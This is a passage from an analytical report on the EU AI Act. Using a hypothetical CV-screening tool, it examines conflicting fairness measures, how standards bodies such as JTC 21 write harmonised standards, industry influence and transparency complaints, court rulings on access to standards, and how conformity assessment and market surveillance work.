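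Equality law also makes separate pass marks hard to defend, because they treat people differently because of their ethnic origin. Governments and employers may take positive action to compensate for disadvantages, within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice ruled against a Bremen law that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in areas of work where women were under-represented. The employer would face less legal risk if it dropped a criterion that the job does not need, such as a career without gaps, or advertised the vacancy more widely.

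Equality law therefore narrows the choice of measure without settling it. Courts also judge one employer's practice at a time, whereas the firm may sell its tool to hundreds of employers, each with different applicants. If 45 people in group B were qualified instead of 30, the same tool with the same error rates would select about 41 people from the group, and the ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.92. A laboratory can test error rates before the sale, provided that the tool treats similar CVs alike everywhere, but selection rates and precision depend on who applies. Product testing favours error rates because they are convenient to measure, even if nobody has argued that they are the fairest measure.

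### The critique of acceptable risk

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission thereby equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. Deciding what is acceptable is a value judgement, but the Act mostly leaves it to developers. An engineer knows more about error rates than a job applicant, but this does not give the engineer a better claim to decide which errors applicants should bear. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also argue that a system cannot be shown to be trustworthy before it is sold, because this takes continuing checks on the technology and on the institutions that use it.

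They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and its effect on public services. The final Act requires providers to keep updating their risk analysis after the sale, which partly addresses the objection about timing, but the objection about who decides still applies.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the argument about values. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 publications and classed 33 as empirical, but none of the 33 had EU citizens as participants. Results also varied by task, with Japanese respondents trusting chatbots less for parenting advice than for questions about sorting waste. We cannot predict from these studies whether job applicants in Europe would trust a certified tool.

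People tend to trust automated decisions more when a human is involved, and Laux and colleagues warn that they may do so even when the human has little influence on the outcome. An employer could therefore reassure applicants by promising that a recruiter makes the final decision, even if she reads only the applications the system ranks highest.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable account of certification. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, but they can rely on the CE marking instead, and regulators oversee the process behind it. People rely on lifts in the same way. But a building's owner and visitors both want the lift not to fall, whereas an employer and a rejected applicant may want different things from a CV-screening tool, so a marking that reassures the employer may not reassure the applicant.

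### Product safety and individual rights

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights protection. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They trace the difficulties to three familiar problems in technology law: technology changes faster than legislation, the way lawmakers frame a technology limits what they regulate, and institutions tend to keep their established methods. In an earlier version, they warned that the Act might deliver too little of both kinds of protection.

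Applying the triage firm's method to discrimination shows one such difference. Suppose the CV firm wrote a similar limit into its risk file, allowing its tool to reject at most one applicant in 1,000 because of ethnic origin. An applicant who proved she was rejected for that reason would still win her case, because the right belongs to her as an individual and the rarity of the violation is no defence.

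A single missed heart attack does not make triage software illegal, so a provider can sensibly set a tolerance for such errors. No tolerance is lawful for direct discrimination, because rejecting even one applicant over their ethnic origin is illegal. The difference is smaller for indirect discrimination, which involves comparing groups and weighing the employer's reasons and is therefore closer to risk management. Liability law also narrows the difference, since a patient harmed by software that meets every standard may be able to claim damages.

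Lawyers have also objected that rights cannot be measured. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, contrasts the Act with the measurable limits in rules such as the toy directive. It describes the Act as the first product law with almost no clearly quantified criteria, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of quantifying human rights. Human dignity is a good example. Laux and colleagues note that the Commission's expert group on AI treated dignity as absolute in its 2019 guidelines, so that nobody may balance it against other interests. Such a rule can be written as a ban but not as a percentage, and Article 5 of the Act contains several bans.

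Non-discrimination is different because the CV tool's results can be measured in several conflicting ways, and more precise measurement would not resolve the conflict.

Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, defends combining the two traditions. The Act relies on Article 114, the treaty provision that lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of its internal market. Marusvić argues that the article's role has shifted from opening up trade to building a regulated market that protects public interests, including fundamental rights. This is a good answer to the objection that rights have no place in a market law, but it does not help a provider decide which groups to compare or which measure to use.

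### How standards bodies handle value conflicts

A standards committee could choose a fairness measure for all providers, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards usually avoid hard normative questions. They expect the accuracy standard to specify procedures and leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, the authorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also doubts that the Act or its standards will answer the legal and political questions the requirements raise.

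Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, find that two documents JTC 21 has already approved, on data governance and on unwanted bias, also avoid the dispute over what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. Neither is a harmonised standard, and the document on unwanted bias adopts an international text, which had to suit countries with different views of equality. Europeans should find agreement somewhat easier because they share a body of fundamental rights law. Even so, Davis and Schmidt see a risk that the standards will be either too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and societal values.

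In 2025 the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. An equality lawyer could improve the standard by explaining to the technical committee why separate pass marks are risky. But expertise cannot settle whether equal selection rates matter more than equal error rates, and the committee's members have no mandate from voters to decide this.

In a later article, *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt compare three ways forward:

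- Standards bodies could answer the hard questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so.
- They could follow whatever consensus already exists. This leaves the unresolved questions to developers and users, and may create a false sense of safety.
- They could require providers to test their systems in a prescribed way and publish the results, so that people closer to the decision can judge them.

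The researchers recommend publication. For the CV tool, a standard could require the firm to publish the full table of pass marks. An employer, its works council or an equality body could then see that the tool has equal error rates but a selection ratio of 0.69. This would require agreement only on what to measure, which a technical committee is competent to decide, and not on a definition of fairness.

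However, an employer with a full set of figures might simply buy the tool with the highest precision. Publication works better if someone with a reason to object also reads the results and has the power to act on them.

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards should supply the methods and sector-specific profiles should set the thresholds. In their example, a profile for clinical software would require the system's confidence estimates to be equally reliable across demographic groups. This property, called calibration, is closely related to equal precision. The profile would give providers a clear target, but by the arithmetic above it would generally rule out equal error rates when the groups differ. A recruitment profile would involve a similar choice, so dividing the work by sector does not avoid the value judgement. It does make it possible to consult the people affected,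 since recruiters, trade unions and equality bodies are easier to identify for recruitment than for AI in general.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, considers discrimination and other non-physical harms difficult to cover with precise standards. The CV example suggests that standards can specify precisely how to measure unequal treatment, but that a precise limit on it is much harder to justify.

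### Courts after the sale

Defenders of the Act can reply that standards do not finally determine what rights require. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements. A firm could follow every harmonised standard and still sell a tool that leads to unlawful discrimination, and an employer using it could not rely on the CE marking as a defence. Judges would therefore continue to interpret the right to equal treatment.

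The reply is correct, but it depends on somebody bringing a case. A rejected applicant knows her own result, but not that the tool selected 45 people from one group and 31 from the other. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence against the employer. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain significant decisions about them. She could learn from this why she scored badly, but probably not how her group as a whole fared.

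People may also be less inclined to complain about discrimination by an algorithm, as Laux and colleagues cite research suggesting that it provokes less outrage than discrimination by a person. In some countries, trade unions and equality bodies can act on behalf of individuals, but they too need figures for the whole group of applicants.

### What the documentation reveals

The Act could supply some of these figures, because it requires the technical file to state how accurate the system is for specific groups. But the firm could formally comply with figures that hide the problem. Out of 100 people in each group, the tool is right about 40 qualified and 45 unqualified people in group A, and about 24 and 63 in group B. Its accuracy is therefore 85% for group A and 87% for group B, which makes it look slightly better for the group it selects less often.

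The file reveals the choice only if it includes measures that can conflict. An assessor could ask for selection rates, error rates and precision for each group, and the reason for preferring one of these measures. Rejected applicants would still not see the file. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts considerable uncertainty in enforcement and proposes adapting the EU's open data practices so that authorities, companies and affected people can learn quickly from one another. Published fairness results would help them learn, for example, whether a ratio of 0.69 is unusually low or typical for recruitment software.

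### Impact assessments under Article 27

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover:

- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

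The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. It can build on any data protection impact assessment it has already carried out.

The assessment adds context the provider lacks. A public hospital that wants to use the CV tool knows who usually applies for its jobs. It could run the tool on past applications, find a selection ratio of 0.69 and investigate the cause. If the tool is penalising career breaks, the hospital could ask the firm to remove that criterion, or buy a different product. The assessment also brings the decision closer to the people affected, as Laux and colleagues recommend, although the hospital still makes the decision.

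The hospital has to rely on information from the provider, and Article 27 does not specify a fairness measure either. Two hospitals could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same tool from the same figures. The duty also applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that screens 100,000 applicants a year with the CV tool does not have to carry out the assessment.

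## Who writes the standards, and with what authority

Providers make many of the value judgements that the AI Act leaves open, and JTC 21 makes others when it decides what a provider must test, record and justify. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and voters do not elect the committee's experts. Yet their standards gain legal effect once the Commission cites them. The Court of Justice has considered the legal status of harmonised standards in a case about crushed stone and a later one about toys.

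### Crushed stone and the status of standards

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier after a mineral in the crushed stone it had laid under a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the building. Their contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard, since the EU treaties give the Court power to interpret acts of EU institutions, and CEN, which wrote the standard, is not one.

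The Court decided that it could, in four steps:

1. It may interpret a measure that implements EU law even if a body outside the institutions wrote it.
2. A harmonised standard is such a measure, because a product that follows it enjoys the presumption of conformity and its maker can sell it throughout the Union.
3. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission orders it, monitors the work and gives the result legal effect by publishing the reference.
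4. The standard therefore forms part of EU law.

The judges accepted that a producer could still prove compliance by other means. They held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts in deciding whether the stone met the contract. They did not decide whether a company or a citizen can have a standard annulled. They referred to "detailed monitoring" by the Commission but set no general test for how closely it must watch the drafting.

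The European Ombudsman found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the European Commission's statement of January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce. In its reply, the Commission said that since the 2016 judgment it had revised its template for standardisation requests, written guidance for officials who check standards, and moved citations of standards from the Official Journal's series for notices to its series for legislation. It also listed a handbook on standardisation, but the edition it cites dates from 2015, before the judgment.

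The change of series may matter most. EN 18286 took effect through an implementing decision, which is itself an act of the Commission. An opponent of a standard could therefore challenge the decision that cites it in court, even if the standard itself turns out to be beyond challenge.

### Toys and the right to read the law

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024) recounts the second case, *Public.Resource.Org*. In 2018, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024.

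EU rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold a text if releasing it would harm somebody's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Standards organisations had such an interest because they sell their standards. But the Court had already held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and people must be able to find out what the law requires. A parent who cannot read the toy standards cannot check whether a toy meets them. The judges concluded that the public interest prevailed, so the Commission had to release the texts.

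The Court decided the case on the public interest alone, without ruling on whether copyright protects a standard that is part of the law. The applicants had argued that it does not, and the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had agreed. Someone who obtains a copy of a standard from the Commission therefore cannot be sure that they may post it online.

Both sides claimed a good result from the judgment. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) welcomed the Court's refusal to follow the Advocate General. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset" of European standardisation, because national standards bodies could hardly keep selling standards that the Commission must provide for free. Standards organisations rely on those sales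 to finance their work, according to *Is it really all about the money*, a legal article on the judgment. If that income shrinks, the money will have to come from elsewhere, most likely from companies with an interest in the standards' content. Free access could therefore make the drafting more dependent on industry, unless public money replaces the sales.

### Whether the AI standards are free

A third judgment, of 21 April 2026, extended the principle to international standards. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce the EU's cigarette emission limits, and the directive that sets them refers to ISO standards for the measurement methods. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the Court held that individuals must have effective access to such standards free of charge. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams,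 2026) adds that the EU would have to bear the costs. CEN and CENELEC (2026) noted that the Court had again not addressed whether copyright exists.

If the Court's reasoning applies to AI as it does to toys, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since the Commission cited it in October 2026. The Commission has accepted that it must disclose standards with legal effect, so anyone should be able to request the text and receive it for free. But a request takes longer than opening a web page, and anyone who does not make one has to buy the standard from a national standards body. The 2026 judgment requires effective access, which arguably means more than answering individual requests.

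The Commission argues that the judgment on toys does not apply to the six standards still in draft, because a text produces no legal effects before its citation. It takes the same view of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions. This is a defensible reading of a judgment about finished standards. In practice, however, apart from the comment period during the enquiry, the public gains a right to the text only when the chance to change it has passed.

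A further difficulty may arise if a European standard refers providers to an international standard for a test method. The two largest international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, have sued the Commission over its decision to grant access to their texts. According to the summary in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, and that it did not assess separately whether an overriding public interest covers international standards as opposed to harmonised ones. The tobacco judgment appears to weaken the second argument.

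### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one from online sources for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had named as members in their posts, and found a few more in speaker biographies. It also interviewed more than ten people active in the field. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire two months later, in March 2025, and its results were very different.

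| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Public profiles and posts | Experts' own answers |
| People covered | 143 | Number not stated by the Commission |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% (54 and 24 people) | Less than half |
| Other groups | Academia and think tanks 16%, civil society 9% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together more than half |

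The questionnaire is the weaker evidence in one respect, because the Commission reported its result to the Ombudsman without a response rate and only participants can see the full results. A trade union representative has from the start chaired the task group that ran it, so civil society experts may have been more inclined to answer. The campaign group could not confirm every membership on its list, and it says there is no reason to assume a bias in who advertises their role. That is doubtful, because consultants can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn and so have more reason to do it than civil servants.

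The campaign group's study cannot by itself show that companies and consultancies hold a majority on the committee. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts in January 2025. If there were exactly 200, the study missed 57 of them, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 worked for them, to 68%, if all did.

Differences in classification could also explain much of the gap between the two counts, even if they cover nearly the same committee. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on a questionnaire but be counted as a consultant by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The majority the group found would disappear if only seven of the 78 people moved to the other category, because 71 of 143 is just under half.

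The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission's account had changed thirteen months later, when it cited the questionnaire but added that it held no official statistics. It could settle the matter by having every expert register an employer.

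### Votes, pens and line managers

Experts debate drafts in the working groups, but national standards bodies vote on them. Companies have more weight in those bodies, at least in the three countries whose committee lists the campaign group examined. Industry makes up more than half of the members of France's AI committee, and civil society makes up 4%. Civil society has two of the 89 members on the British committee, and industry holds 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee.

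A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One long-serving expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from seven countries had raised their hands to make similar points, and that they turned out to have the same line manager. The source is anonymous and the story may be an extreme case, though a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described something similar. A chair would have trouble noticing this because, according to the European Commission, the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but no other affiliation. Participants who see support from several countries can therefore mistake one company's policy for a European consensus.

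Corporate Europe Observatory also objects that Microsoft hosted JTC 21's February 2024 plenary meeting in its Dublin office, and that Microsoft staff regularly lead at least three national delegations. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting. Delegation leaders must present the position that their national committee has agreed, but they still have some influence over that position and how firmly they defend it.

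The large companies lost the best-documented conflict. According to one expert who sat on both the international and the European committees, American technology firms pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management under the AI Act. Microsoft staff had edited it at the international level. JTC 21 went through it line by line, kept what fitted the Act and wrote the rest itself, and the Commission ruled that the international text was unsuitable. The campaign group estimates that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspect that companies welcomed the delay, though nobody has shown this. The companies' numbers and experience evidently did not decide the outcome, but in this case the Commission had a clear legal reason to object. A company that wants a weaker test, or a recommendation in place of a requirement, is less likely to meet such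 resistance.

### The organisations that public money brings in

EU law guarantees smaller firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers a place in standardisation, and the Commission funds one organisation to represent each group. None of the four organisations can vote. Their funding covers all their standardisation work, of which AI is a small part.

| Organisation | Interest | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
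|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group; active in several working groups |

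The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU money offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills still hold them back. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC told the campaign group that collecting all the feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents, while some other participants had been working on standardisation for twenty years.

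Their influence comes mostly from arguing well in the working groups, where drafts take shape without formal votes. Other groups without a guaranteed place also take part, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. According to the ETUC, in October 2025 ANEC presented a checklist it had written for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. The Commission says that clearly more civil society experts take part in this work than in work on other safety regulations. Even so, they may be short of staff, since JTC 21 has five working groups and several drafts in progress at once.

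### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory tried the ordinary routes first. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the minutes of the working group on quality management. The Commission answered on 28 August that it held no such documents. By then the group had already complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July, as her case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), records. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

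- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants disclose which clients they represent
- open minutes and working documents to the public
- improve the balance between interests

Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, sent the Commission 13 questions, and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She noted that standards writers must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones. She also noted that following a harmonised standard can in practice be a company's only way to prove compliance. This conflicts with the official view that the standards are voluntary.

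The Commission replied in February 2026. The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. That objection is sound for this rule but not for the request for names and employers, because a Microsoft engineer can disclose the job and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that the organisations' procedures are their own affair.

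In her letter of April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, praised the detail of the reply but observed that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations develop the AI standards more transparently, so she evidently did not accept that their procedures are purely internal. She cannot force the Commission to comply, and when she made the request it had already cited EN 18286, which was drafted under the old rules.

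### Delegating public power

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The Act's requirements are broad, and companies that follow the standards don't have to defend their own interpretation of the requirements, so most will treat the standards as the law. Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, adds that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret what fundamental rights require.

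EU law has limited the delegation of power to outside bodies since *Meroni* (1958), when the Court of Justice held that an institution may give them clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion over policy. Formally, harmonised standards avoid this limit because CEN and CENELEC only propose a text and the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. Whether they avoid it in substance depends on how much the Commission can decide in practice.

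Defenders of the system argue that a ministry would struggle to write test methods for language systems without the people who build them, and would probably consult the same engineers less openly. Giorgi, though critical, agrees that putting every technical detail into legislation would make the law even more complex. Consensus is a second safeguard, and it has had some effect. National bodies rejected the draft on quality management at the enquiry, even though the working group had agreed on it unanimously. Finally, the Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and Parliament or a government can object to one that it has cited.

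These controls work better against a standard that contradicts the Act than against a choice the Act permits. JTC 21 might, for example, have to decide whether providers of recruitment software must report selection rates for each ethnic group or only error rates. Either version could satisfy the wording of Article 10, and the Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the law and the proper procedure. Parliament could object only if the standard fell short of the Act's requirements, which neither version would clearly do. The committee's choice would therefore stand, although it affects which kinds of discrimination an inspector can detect.

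Giorgi argues that private organisations may settle technical details but should not decide about fundamental rights. That division is hard to apply to the reporting rule for recruitment software, because a single clause does both. Lawmakers could take such clauses back one at a time, by writing the duty to report selection rates into the Act and leaving the method of calculating them to JTC 21. To do that, they would need to know which clauses were disputed and who argued for what, but the minutes that record this are confidential.

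## How conformity is checked and the rules enforced

Employers and job applicants can rarely test a CV-screening tool themselves, so they depend on checks by others. For CV screening and most other listed high-risk uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, and public authorities can intervene after the sale.

### The two routes in Article 43

Article 43 contains two procedures. Under Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its own system and no outside body takes part. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation, and issues a certificate if both meet the requirements. The type of system determines the procedure:

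| High-risk system | Who assesses it before the sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| The seven other areas on the Act's list, including employment | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |

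A notified body can examine the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It gets access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and the notified body audits the provider during that time. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

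The EU's Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that member states use to specify what each notified body may assess. Eleven codes cover regulated products, three cover biometric systems and eight cover technologies, such as systems that process text. No code covers recruitment, education or credit, so no notified body could certify the CV firm's tool under the Act, though the firm could hire a consultant to examine it.

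Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. No cited standard yet covers any of these requirements, since EN 18286 concerns Article 17. If these rules applied today, every such manufacturer would need a notified body to check its product.

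### What a cited standard changes

A cited standard can determine whether an outside body examines a biometric system, but it makes no difference to who checks the CV tool. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the maker of a face recognition system will have to go to a notified body, while the CV firm will still assess itself with just as little guidance.

The standard matters to the CV firm later, when an inspector questions its work. Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on bias, and an inspector suspects that the tool is biased. If the firm followed the standard, the inspector must presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. To overcome the presumption, the inspector has to show one of the following:

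- The firm did not actually follow the standard, for example because it tested too few CVs.
- The standard does not cover the requirement in question.
- The standard itself is inadequate.

If the firm used its own method, it must justify that method by explaining why it compared error rates and not selection rates, and why 300 CVs from one ethnic group were enough. If the explanation is poor, the inspector can find a breach without proving that the tool harmed a particular applicant.

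If a national authority's action exposes a fault in the standard, Article 81 requires the Commission to start the formal objection procedure. An inspection of a single product can therefore lead the Commission to restrict or end the presumption of conformity for every company that uses the standard.

### The CV tool from technical file to CE marking

Suppose the firm wants to start selling its tool in January 2028. It has to take these steps:

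1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. If it has implemented EN 18286, it can go through the standard clause by clause.
2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. This includes comparing the test results with the pass marks that it set in advance.
3. It verifies that the way it actually developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after the sale, match the file.
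4. It signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, listing the harmonised standards it used, and keeps the declaration and the file for ten years.
5. It adds the CE marking, which for software can be digital if users can easily find it.
6. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database, with the intended purpose, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration.

None of these steps requires anyone outside the firm to read the technical file. If an employee discovers in step 2 that the tool finds 70% of qualified applicants, below the pass mark of 75%, she has to report this to managers who have already promised customers a January launch. The firm may not simply lower the mark after the test, but an outsider would learn of a change only by asking for earlier versions of the file.

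The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty applies. If the firm later modifies the tool substantially, for example by adding scores for video interviews, it must repeat the assessment. If the tool keeps learning, the firm can avoid repeating the assessment for expected changes by describing them in the original file and assessing them at the start.

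Employers who use the tool must keep its logs for at least six months and inform their workers' representatives before they introduce a high-risk system at the workplace. They must also tell applicants that they use such a system to make or support decisions about them.

### A trial run of self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, self-assessed software that recognises emotions from faces. The software was originally part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. In place of the missing standards, they used a catalogue of assessment questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They rebuilt the old model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The catalogue covers six dimensions, but they had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

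| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recognising four emotions | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence in its answer | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

With four emotions, entropy is highest when each gets a probability of 25%, which gives ln 4, or 1.386. The original model's entropy was 1.38, so it gave the four emotions almost equal probabilities for every face, even though it picked the right one more than half the time. Its documentation reported accuracy, so the researchers found the problem only when they ran further tests. This is their most useful finding, because the CV firm's own assessment consists largely of examining documentation.

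The improved model passed and exceeded the 60% minimum for accuracy. The researchers described its differences between groups as acceptable but gave no limit for an acceptable difference. The model recognised almost 70% of the emotions of Caucasian people and 62% of those of African-American people. Its accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%. The researchers did not correct this because they found no suitable data and older people were not the installation's main audience.

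An outside examiner might have judged the model more strictly than the researchers did. The improved model's average confidence is 79%, but it is right 68% of the time. If both figures come from the same images, the model is overconfident by about ten percentage points, yet the researchers counted its rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. The labels for race and age also came from another AI program, whose mistakes would distort the fairness figures.

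Autischer and colleagues do not present the exercise as a legal conformity assessment. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so a commercial provider could not use internal control without cited harmonised standards. The researchers also assessed only one system, which was their own. With no customers waiting for it, they had less reason than a company with a launch date to call a gap acceptable.

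### From legal articles to tests

An assessor also needs to know what to check. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort the Act's high-risk requirements into eleven groups. Seven come from the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, and the other four are quality management, risk management, documentation and record keeping. Buscemi and colleagues divide each group into smaller requirements and search technical standards, an audit manual, data protection practice and research papers for ways to verify them.

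Each method is either a control, which establishes that a procedure or safeguard exists, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The researchers list seven methods for robustness, five of them tests. One compares a model's confidence with its actual performance, which would have raised the question about the emotion recognition model.

They also list seven methods for human oversight, all of which are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that a person can take control of the system at any time. The CV tool would pass, since the recruiter can overrule its ranking. An assessor could test whether she does by planting 20 qualified applicants near the bottom of the ranking and counting how many she moves up. This would take a day or two of a recruiter's time, and an inspector would learn more about oversight from it than from a description of the override button.

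Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete or that it is the only correct reading of the law. They tried it on one high-risk system from the car industry. That trial can show that the method is usable, but it can hardly show that two assessors would reach the same verdict. The list can help an assessor check that the provider has done stress tests, but somebody else must still decide how well the system has to perform in them.

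### What inspectors can demand and order

After the sale, Articles 74 to 82 and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance govern supervision. Authorities can demand the technical file and full access to the data used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found that tests and documents are not enough. According to the European Commission's information page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can also monitor systems remotely and propose joint investigations with the Commission.

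The general regulation allows inspections without notice and lets authorities buy products under a false identity. An inspector could therefore open an account as an employer and submit 500 pairs of CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair has a name typical of an ethnic minority. That CV might score lower in 300 pairs and higher in 200. If the name made no difference, a result this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. It would be strong evidence of direct discrimination, obtained without seeing the source code.

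An authority that finds a breach must order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. The firm can hardly collect new data and retrain its model that quickly, so it might have to switch off the scores or stop selling the tool in the meantime. The firm must also correct every copy on the EU market, including those outside the country that inspected it.

If the firm does nothing, the authority can provisionally ban the tool and notify the Commission and the other states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If no one objects, all the national authorities must restrict the tool. If someone does, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified. A small country's authority can therefore get a product taken off the market across the EU, so other governments have a reason to care how well it does its work.

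### Systems that comply and still present a risk

Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It must first consult the body responsible for the fundamental rights concerned. It can then require the provider to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the measure is justified.

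Suppose the CV tool has passed every test and most hospitals in a region use it. An applicant whom it scores badly, perhaps because she spent six years caring for a parent, is now rejected by all of them. Each hospital's use might be lawful by itself, but the harm comes from so many hospitals using the same tool, which the firm could not test for before the sale. An authority might require the firm to change how the tool treats career breaks.

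The presumption of conformity does not protect a firm under Article 82, because the authority already accepts that the firm has complied. The article therefore helps guard against weak standards, but it also makes standards less useful to companies, since a provider that has followed all of them may still have to redesign its product. Companies can reasonably object that "other aspects of public interest" is an open-ended phrase, and no decision or judgment seems to have narrowed it yet.

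### Complaints, explanations and equality bodies

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential for effective enforcement. The authority must take a complaint into account, but unlike a data protection authority, it has no explicit duty under the Act to tell the complainant the outcome.

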